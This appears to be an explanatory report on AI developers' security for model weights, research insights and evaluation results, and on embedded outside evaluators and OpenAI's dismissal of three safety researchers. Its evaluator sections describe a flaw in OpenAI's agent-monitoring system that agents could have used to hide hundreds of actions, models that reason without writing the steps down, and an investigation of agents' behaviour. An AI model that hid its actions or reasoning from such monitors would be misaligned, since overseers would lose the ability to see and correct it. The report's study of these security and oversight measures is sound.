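At levels 4 and 5, RAND expects security to reshape how the organisation works, and some of the rules affect employees' private lives. At level 4, staff need approval for foreign travel and must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. The company reviews papers and blog posts that touch on sensitive work before publication. People in powerful technical roles must take holidays so that their stand-ins have a chance to notice misconduct.

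Level 5 bans remote work on insights and may require staff to live on or beside the site. It also limits access to people with security clearance from a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. This would shut out many able researchers, however trustworthy. RAND considers the ban on belonging to two top compartments particularly hard to reconcile with AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields.

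The secure buildings and clearances that these levels require can take years to arrange, and some measures may be impossible without government help. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could use existing technology to build level 5 facilities for running finished models, if they accept limited connections and software that does not change. Those conditions would be much harder on researchers, who change their software all the time.

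Level 2 includes a way for employees to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. The report does not explain how this would work for someone who discovers a safety problem inside a compartment and wants to raise it with a colleague outside it.

### How much the evidence can support

The levels rest mainly on expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists around a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten of whom attended in person and ten of whom contributed asynchronously. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, searched the literature for past cases of theft, and asked participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to comment on a draft.

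To set the levels, RAND's researchers asked experts yes-or-no questions about whether each kind of attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce the risk. They combined the answers into scores on a five-point scale, then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find places where a level looked too weak or too strong. The scores show how many experts thought an attack could work, not how often it would succeed. The researchers refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix contains the Dr. Chen scenarios and no scores.

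RAND did not test the levels at a company. Nobody measured whether level 3 catches more thieves than level 2, or how much either slows research. The Dr. Chen example explains the design clearly, but it is a story written to illustrate the levels and can't count as evidence that the design works.

The choice of experts matters too. Four participants specialised in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in hardware security and three in human intelligence attacks, meaning attempts to get secrets through people. Only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. This is a sensible group to ask how a spy would steal research findings, but it is less qualified to judge what happens to research when colleagues can't read each other's code. The experience of wartime weapons laboratories may be a better guide to that.

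### Where the experts agreed and split

The experts strongly agreed that insights need fairly sophisticated compartmentalization. They also agreed that insiders and spies who work through people are among the main dangers, and they largely agreed on what belongs in levels 1 and 2.

Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential to defend against states. Each group may have been generalising from the attacks it knew best. The hidden recorder at OpenAI gives some support to the intelligence specialists' concern about eavesdropping, although staff found it in a routine check, without any special building.

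Experts disagreed most sharply over measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they differed on whether the benefit would justify the cost in a particular organisation.

The report cannot settle that dispute because RAND deliberately put no figure on the harm from losing an insight and has not measured the downsides of separation. A developer's answer will depend partly on how much it thinks its secrets are worth. Going beyond level 2 or 3 is hard to justify if Buck is right that the leading companies have few valuable secrets. But if a recipe saves hundreds of millions of dollars and a foreign state is trying to steal it, even level 4 might be worthwhile.

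An insight may no longer give a company an advantage by the time builders finish a secure facility. To protect a discovery at level 5, the company would therefore have to start building before it makes the discovery. It would have to accept the expense and disruption because it expects its future research to be worth stealing.

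## Model weights and the details of who can reach them

Most employees of an AI developer can do their jobs without a copy of the model weights. So the developer can keep these very large files on a few servers and let almost everyone use the model through an interface that returns only its answers. The developer cannot confine research findings or details about who can access the weights in the same way, because people can pass them on in conversation.

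RAND (2024) chose to study weights partly because they looked easier to protect. A model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, contains much less information, and more people need it, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers working to make the model run faster. Losing the weights is also worse, because a thief who has them needs only the architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. Rebuilding a model from know-how takes data and a great deal of computing power.

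Preventing people from copying a model's weights does not stop them from using the model without permission. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group of unauthorised users reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026. A developer can block such users once it notices them, but not a thief who runs a stolen copy.

### RAND's limits on people and interfaces

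RAND interviewed more than 30 experts for the 2024 report, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. The report introduced five security levels, which RAND later adapted for research findings. The strictest rules about who may access the weights begin at level 3, which is meant to protect against disloyal employees and criminal groups.

At level 3, nobody may open the weights on an ordinary networked computer. Authorised staff must use one of a few access methods, each of which makes copying harder in a different way.

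| Kind of access | What prevents copying | RAND's suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approved functions, such as sending the model a question | Security staff check that nobody can use the function to extract the weights | None |
| Running any code on a server with capped output | Very little data can leave the server | 100 people |
| Running any code in an isolated room | The room has no network connection, and no storage devices go in or out | 50 people |
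| Making a full copy | Several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy | 20 people |

The check on approved functions has to be strict. Even a function that returns only one weight could let an engineer collect the whole model by calling it billions of times.

The number of people with access matters even when the developer limits how much data each of them can take out. If the weights take up S gigabytes and each of n people can take out q gigabytes a month, together they can copy the model in S ÷ (n × q) months. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month. One person would then need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to copy a one-terabyte model. But RAND also advises developers to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, because a compressed or partial copy may work well enough. At a tenth of the size, one person would need about eight years, and fifty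 people, or one hacker in control of their 50 accounts, would need two months.

RAND separately suggests capping total yearly output at less than 1 per cent of the weights' size, which would prevent the 50 accounts from extracting the weights. The two suggestions conflict for a model of this size, because one researcher using her full quota would exhaust the total in ten months. A developer would have to enforce the total and make researchers share it.

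Level 3 also requires people to renew their access permissions periodically. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and security staff must review sensitive actions before they happen. RAND admits that this review may cause significant delays. It also notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), break these rules because they give full access to the weights.

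The experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless only the low tens of people have access, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces ease the conflict, because researchers with good tools have less need for direct access to the weights. Its limits of 100, 50 and 20 people are best read as rough judgements.

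Some of RAND's proposals have since come into use. In 2024, its experts argued heatedly over whether limits on outgoing data would work at all, and Anthropic introduced preliminary limits the following year. RAND considered level 5 unachievable in 2024, but by 2026 it thought existing technology was enough for level 5 facilities that only run finished models.

Companies' defences may have improved too. A February 2024 talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, placed most AI companies between levels 2 and 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3 in 2026. Both estimates come from outsiders, so they are weak evidence of progress.

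### How Anthropic approves access

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for managing catastrophic risks, assigned each model a safety level until 2026. A model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These levels differ from RAND's, although Anthropic lists RAND's report among the guidance it follows. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution while it was still determining whether the model required it.

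Anthropic (2026) still displays its October 2024 plans for ASL-3 on its policy page. It intended to give researchers good tools that did not access the weights directly, and to remove permanent, high-level access to the weights.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how an employee gets access to model weights. She proves her identity with a physical security key and writes a justification. A second person must then authorise the request at the time she makes it. Her permission expires automatically after a limited period.

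A hacker who has only her password lacks the key, and one who controls both her laptop and the key still needs someone else's approval. Permissions also expire, so security staff have fewer active ones to monitor. The approver is the weak point, because he may stop reading the justifications if he receives several requests a day and has never refused one.

Anthropic added more than 100 controls for ASL-3. About 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related jobs at the time. It requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that protects the weights, and uses Claude to help review routine changes to shorten engineers' wait. It says these reviews have not significantly slowed engineering, but gives no measurements. Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic commits to minimise and monitor access to weights, but unlike RAND, it sets no maximum number of people who may have access.

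### Which insiders the standard covers

On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the list of people the standard had to protect against. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The revised version excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders".

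Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so a skilled hacker in the sales department who has no such access and can't request it would not qualify.

Anthropic still limits access by the people it excluded, since the two-person procedure applies to employees who request access. But it no longer promises to show that it is "highly protected" against theft by them.

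Anthropic called the revision minor, but outside critics disagreed. They pointed out that Anthropic had not said how many employees could request access, or what counted as a system that processes weights. If the phrase covers every system where staff work with a model other than through a restricted interface, the exclusion might apply to a large share of the technical staff. The critics also noted that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic still promises strong protection against organised cybercrime, which seems hard to provide if the accounts of excluded employees are an easy way in.

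According to the critics, Anthropic reasoned that stolen weights add little to the danger of an amateur building a weapon. It also argued that the risks from a model able to do a junior researcher's work, another trigger for ASL-3, do not depend on theft. The critics replied that someone might steal a model for commercial reasons, and it could then spread widely. They added that an automated researcher would be well worth stealing, and that a less careful developer might use it to speed up its own work.

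The two-person procedure partly addresses the worry about hijacked accounts, because a hacker would have to get a request past a second employee. It helps less against a trusted engineer with a plausible reason for asking. The critics' strongest point is that Anthropic hasn't said how many people the exclusion covers. The exclusion would matter little if it covered 20 people, but it would remove much of the promise if it covered half the engineers. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the number.

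Some critics also suspected that Anthropic had changed the standard because it could not meet the old one. The timing gives some reason for this suspicion but does not prove it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* would have allowed the company to comply through temporary measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network.

The RSP's security standard covers attacks by corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that these include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also rent out data centres. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security, including approval for access. RAND's level 3 is stricter and would give no third-party service access to the weights.

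The February 2026 rewrite of the policy changed what outsiders can hold Anthropic to. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy required particular protections at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not provide them in time. Anthropic had said it would delete the weights as a last resort. The new policy relies on published safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and on Risk Reports that estimate the danger from Anthropic’s models. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

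Critics could compare Anthropic's controls with a fixed standard and a list of attackers under the old policy. The new policy gives them more explanation, but they have to judge whether Anthropic's argument about risk is sound, which is difficult without the confidential details. A change in April 2026 may help because it lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company that oversees some of its decisions, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

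### Why weight-access details need their own protection

Someone who wanted to steal the weights could use a list of the people who can reach them to decide whom to bribe, befriend or threaten. RAND's collection of real cases includes a newspaper report that Russia forced Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their families. RAND's level 5 includes physical protection and help from counterintelligence specialists for employees who handle sensitive material. A two-person rule makes each name less useful, because a thief must recruit or deceive two people, but a thief with the whole list could choose the two most promising.

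Staff whose names leak are also harder to replace than leaked passwords. If a foreign intelligence service learns who can access the weights, the developer has to move those people to other work or protect them for as long as they stay in their roles.

The former Anthropic security worker's talk gives the example of Chinese state hackers who stole 22 million records from a US government personnel database. Applicants for security clearance have to disclose their debts, past relationships and foreign contacts, which a blackmailer could use. The CIA kept its staff records in a separate database, but it often posts officers abroad disguised as diplomats. Diplomats who should have had clearance but were missing from the stolen records stood out as likely CIA officers, and the United States had to withdraw a number of them.

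A developer can reveal who has access to its model weights by hiding that information clumsily. If it removes those people from the staff directory, a thief can identify them by looking for people who enter the office but aren't listed. It would be safer to leave the directory unchanged and keep the permissions in a separate system that few people can read.

Descriptions of the security system are also sensitive, because an attacker could use them to find weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it was still reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Every large company has them, such as an old server that would stop working if engineers limited its traffic. A complete list of these exceptions would probably help a thief more than a description of the working controls.

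RAND recommends keeping some of this information from most employees as well as from outsiders. At level 3, a developer may plant fake weights on a poorly guarded server, so that any attempt to open them raises an alarm, and most staff do not know where the fakes are. At level 4, the developer treats important details of the weight security system as sensitive, stores the documents securely, and forbids staff to discuss them outside secure places. But RAND also wants employees to know that the developer monitors access to weights, which may deter them, and the developer can tell them this without explaining how the monitoring works.

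The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) omits some passages, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about the company's current protections. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the complete version. This lets employees judge whether the company is meeting its goals, but a hacker who takes over any of their accounts might read it too. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic gave ordinary staff redacted summaries of its safeguards reports and gave a smaller group fuller versions. That arrangement suits documents that describe particular weaknesses.

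### Proving that the controls work

Several groups need to know who can access the weights to do their jobs. Security staff need to know who holds which permissions so that they can remove old ones. Incident responders need the access records immediately after a suspected theft, at any hour. A developer should authorise these responders in advance, because waiting for approval would give a thief more time to copy data out. RAND advises developers to give staff a way to report suspicious access outside the company, for example to the FBI, in case a senior manager is involved.

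Auditors and testers need different information. RAND would give outside testers the system's design, its code and an employee's credentials, so they can find out what a disloyal employee could do. They don't need to know which employees have debts. Regulators may need the names of people with access after a theft, but seldom before one. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) includes the theft of weights among "critical safety incidents". An official investigating such an incident would want to know who had access that week, and could read the records at the developer's office without taking a copy.

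For everyone else, a developer can publish the result of a check and keep the evidence private. Suppose an auditor picks 50 occasions in the past year when someone accessed the weights. She checks each for a justification, a second person's approval and an expiry time, and also searches for access that never appeared in the approval system. The developer can then publish that 49 of the 50 followed the rules and that it has fixed the cause of the exception, which shows the public how well the procedure works while revealing almost nothing useful to a thief.

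Anthropic's standard calls for sample-based audits of this kind and for attacks by independent experts. The company also holds general security certificates, including one for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A test aimed at the weights is better evidence that a company could keep them from a particular class of thief, because such certificates show only that an auditor has examined the company's security management.

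Developers could also publish how many people can request access, how many can make full copies, how long permissions last, and how often approvers refuse requests. A thief gains little from learning that 60 people can request access if he doesn't know who they are. Outsiders could compare that number with RAND's limits and see whether it was rising. Publishing it would also answer the critics' main question about the 2025 exclusion.

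## Evaluation results and embedded outside evaluators

Many more people need evaluation results than need the model weights. Engineers use the results to fix the model, executives to decide whether to release it, and regulators and outside assessors to check the company's safety claims. A developer therefore has to decide, for each result, who may see it, how much detail they get, and when the restrictions end.

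### Who should see a result, and when

An evaluation result may describe a dangerous capability, reveal a planned launch, help a training team fit the model to the test, or expose the testers to commercial pressure. Each of these risks calls for a different list of people who may see the result.

If evaluators find a prompt that makes a model explain how to break into a power station's computers, their transcript contains a working method of attack. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that people with deep access to a model's safeguards can learn how to bypass them. The evaluators, the security team and the engineers who repair the safeguards need the transcript immediately. The executives who decide about the release need the finding and the evaluators' confidence in it, but seldom the prompt.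 Sales staff and researchers on other projects need neither the finding nor the prompt. The company should immediately warn employees who already use the model in their work if it is unsafe to leave running unattended. It can publish the finding after the repair, but should restrict the prompt as long as it works on any model in use.

Results can also reveal an unannounced launch, because some of the last tests take place shortly before release. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, access to GPT-5 three weeks before its public release (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Anyone who heard that METR had started could have guessed the launch date fairly well. Evaluators, release managers and the staff who write the public documentation need the model's name and schedule, so the ban on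 trading or betting has to cover them. Other employees can manage with a codename and an undated score until the announcement.

The people who train a model should not see the questions in a test that will decide whether it is ready. They can have the score and a description of the failure, for example that the model gives in when a user claims to be a doctor. If they had the exact questions, they could raise the score without fixing the weakness. Sometimes they need real examples to fix it. The evaluators can then share some questions, remove them from the test, and check the fix with new ones.

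To shield evaluators from commercial pressure, a developer should keep the launch team out of their deliberations. The evaluators also don't need to know which customer is waiting for the model. Once they have signed a conclusion, they should send it simultaneously to the responsible executive and the board members who oversee safety, before the launch team hears it, so that nobody can soften it on the way.

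### FrontierMath and the held-out set

A dispute in January 2025 shows why a promise alone is a weak barrier between the people who write a test and the people who train the model. The research organisation Epoch AI had used OpenAI's funding to build FrontierMath, a set of about 300 very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, when earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. Epoch disclosed the funding only around the time of that announcement, and some mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about it.

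Epoch then acknowledged that OpenAI could see a large share of the problems and their solutions. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. The agreement restricted how OpenAI could use the problems, but there was almost no restriction on its access to them. A company could keep such a promise and still gain from seeing the problems, for example by collecting training data on the branches of mathematics they cover or by releasing whichever version of the model scores best on them.

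A held-out set is a group of test problems that the test-maker withholds from the developer, either entirely or by keeping back the solutions. The test-maker runs the model on all the problems and compares its score on the held-out set with its score on the rest. A model that had memorised solutions would do much better on the rest. Epoch planned a held-out set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

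A held-out set of 50 problems can expose crude copying but not subtle tuning. If a model's true success rate is 25 per cent on both 250 shared problems and 50 held-out ones, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 6.7 percentage points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of seven points or more nearly a third of the time, and a gap of 13 points or more about one time in twenty. Testing also makes the held-out problems less secret, because the evaluators must send each one to the model, and a developer that runs the model on its own computers could record it. Unless the evaluators trust the developer not to look, they have to keep writing new problems.

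Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and published the terms. In April 2025 it ran its own test of the released version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. The lower figure doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had updated the problem set. By late 2026 the main argument was about how much an outsider could see of the developer, rather than how much a developer could see of an outsider's test.

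### From reviewed posts to employee-like access

METR's earlier work shows how much control companies used to have over what it published. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, said the redactions from its public report on GPT-5 included details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. METR tested a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) stated that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. Legal staff can judge whether a sentence reveals a secret, but communications staff also consider the company's reputation, which is a poor reason to cut a finding.

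METR had more freedom in another exercise. In February and March 2026, it assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but METR said they had no editorial control.

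On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access comparable to that of its own staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison is slightly too generous, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, whereas a bank cannot choose its inspector.

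A week later, METR and Redwood Research published an account of a pilot OpenAI ran in the summer. Each had sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. The researchers found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

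On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, has published fairly detailed terms. thezvi quotes many of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, announced October 2026 | Two people, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Six people for four months, announced November 2026 |
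| Open | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| Closed or restricted | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Evaluators had escorts and used OpenAI devices that stayed on site | No internal Slack; OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
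| Redactions | Anthropic may require them in narrow categories; METR may dispute them publicly | OpenAI could redact sensitive information; evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | A broad public summary; OpenAI received the full 61-page report | Two reports, with limits on what Apollo may publish from conversations with staff |

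METR's access is unusual even among Anthropic's outside evaluators. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. METR has similar publication rights, but its staff can see much more information.

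### What the closed categories leave out

Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in categories such as model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The worry is reasonable because METR also works with Anthropic's competitors. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could inadvertently carry know-how from one to another. Evaluators can also have security problems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

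But architecture can be directly relevant to safety. Many current models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before answering, and monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. The Wall Street Journal reports that some AI company workers discussed efforts last summer to build models that could reason longer while writing down fewer of the steps. An evaluator who finds nothing alarming in the written reasoning needs to know whether the model does much of its reasoning without writing it down. METR may be able to test this from outside, but a description of the design would make missing reasoning easier to spot. A sensible compromise might let one or two named evaluators read the relevant design on site when a conclusion depends on it, and they could then publish the conclusion without the design.

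Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to ensure that outside groups could not view the company's intellectual property, while at least one colleague worried that METR would get too little access. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that a company's crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. A company that hides all its trade secrets from evaluators may therefore also hide safety evidence.

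### Who decides what the public reads

Someone has to check an evaluator's report before publication, at least while it describes weaknesses that attackers could still exploit. The developer knows best which details would help an attacker, but it also has the most to lose from a bad finding. Review arrangements differ in how easily an outsider could notice if the developer abused its power to review reports.

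After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher working for METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says at the start that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." A reader who trusts METR therefore knows that no other redaction would change the result. In the summer pilot, the evaluators gave up the right to disclose the redactions independently. The public knows that OpenAI removed something, but not whether it was instructions for an attack or an embarrassing fact. METR and Redwood said they expect more transparency next time.

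A developer loses little by letting outside evaluators describe its redactions. METR could write that Anthropic removed two paragraphs about architecture, and that METR thinks one of them should have stayed, without revealing the contents of either. Apollo may also explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo's terms for conversations are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI from the publication of rumors, but they also make a tip's usefulness depend on which records Apollo can access.

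The engineer may also hesitate to speak. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees who are not on the approved list contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but not an employee who wants to raise a problem without the company knowing. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over the handling of sensitive information. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

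In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the November agreements fall well short of that. Most employees can read Slack and talk to colleagues without asking permission. METR's assessment covers a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledged is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce, which will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms, though the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

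OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It has still agreed to considerable access, which according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* includes source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. This may be enough to answer a narrow question about one training run. Lacking the Slack messages would be a bigger problem for an assessor looking for problems that nobody has thought to ask about.

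### Proposals for models used inside the company

Some of the most important evaluation results concern models that the public cannot use yet. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Such models may write training code or generate training data for their successors, so an undetected fault could spread to them.

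*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose four kinds of information about models they use for sensitive work, whether or not the public can also use those models.

- **Capabilities:** how the model relates to released ones, how it scores on tests of AI research skill, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to it.
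- **Use:** which tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the model, and whether anyone has tried to defeat the monitoring.
- **Governance:** which uses the company prohibits, who has access, and how it reviews its rules.

They suggest new test scores at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

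Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would cover two threats, a model misbehaving on its own and an employee misusing it, and assess means, motive and opportunity for each. For a misbehaving model, tests of its skill provide evidence about means, and staged tests that give it a chance to misbehave provide evidence about motive. Its permissions and the monitoring around it provide evidence about opportunity.

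These proposals fill a gap in the law. California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act let developers decide most of what goes into their regular reports on internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to describe how they have used a model, including in developing or testing other models. Neither proposal is backed by a trial showing that such reports prevent accidents, although both build on documents that companies already publish.

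The proposals differ on how much to disclose about employees with access. Charnock and colleagues list the approximate number of these employees among their proposed disclosures. Delaney and colleagues would generally put the number of people at each access level in a confidential annex for regulators, because a disloyal employee could use details of the defences against insiders. An approximate total seems safe to publish, for the same reason as with weights, but a breakdown by team might show a thief which team to target first.

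### Three answers to the confidentiality objection

Developers object that disclosure would give away trade secrets or help attackers. A public summary, a private report and full access each address this objection differently, even for a single figure such as the share of training code changes that a human expert reviews.

In a public summary, a company might state that people review most changes. This tells competitors almost nothing about how the company trains its models, but "most" could mean 51 per cent or 99 per cent, and the public cannot check the claim. Charnock and colleagues still favour public summaries, and suggest that companies delay some details until after a launch. They worry that news of a large shift of computing power to internal work could push rivals to speed up, so they would have companies share such figures only with regulators or with third parties under non-disclosure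 agreements.

A private report answers the objection by limiting the audience instead of the detail, so it can give the exact proportion for each part of the training process. A regulator who receives one every quarter would notice if the figure fell from 90 per cent to 60. An outsider who has read the private version can also vouch for the public one. METR (2025) did this for an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and judged the redactions "justified on balance". But this check covers only what the reviewer was asked to assess. Part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that the reviewers had not assessed whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

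With full access, an assessor need not rely on the company's figure. She can check a sample of changes herself, as an auditor with access to the weights can, and ask the reviewers how closely they read each one. The company has to show her secrets for this, so it protects them by controlling what she takes away. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues list measures that other industries already use, including accounts that expire automatically, records of every file an auditor opens, reading rooms and escorts. The assessors in OpenAI's pilot had escorts and used company devices, and they still found weaknesses. If OpenAI didn't already know about these weaknesses, they would not have appeared in a summary or a private report.

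Full access takes up both company staff's and evaluators' time, and it creates the greatest risk of a leak. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues therefore distinguish three levels of access to the model. The lowest lets evaluators only send it questions and read its output. The middle level also lets them see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. The highest lets them inspect all of its internal workings and retrain it. The researchers suggest the lowest level for a minor update and the highest for a large jump in capability, or for a release decision that depends on the result.

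## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In the week of 28 September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information. They deny this and think they were dismissed for their safety work or their closeness to outside researchers. Much of the dispute is about a use rule, which governs whom employees may talk to about secrets they already know, and by what means.

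### From a news story to the dismissals

Researchers call a model "monitorable" if they can detect misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on a 2025 paper that urged companies to preserve monitorability. Wang was a co-author.

In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. According to The Wall Street Journal, Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt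 about it.

Korbak knew Greenblatt through the Hugging Face investigation. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and OpenAI had made Korbak its technical contact for METR. Korbak says they messaged each other on OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had used a new technique in its Astra model that made the model more powerful but less open about its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff called in several employees and asked Wang, Korbak and Balesni to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They saw that some of the researchers had set their messages with him to disappear. A week later OpenAI called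 the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies giving confidential information to reporters. The three researchers deny sharing any outside the company. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that they had no reason to leak the story because it undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This is plausible but weak evidence, since someone who wanted to stop such designs might have welcomed the publicity.

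### What each side says

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not say what the information was, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The researchers have described what OpenAI told each of them.

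| Researcher | Reason the researcher recalls hearing | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with METR through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
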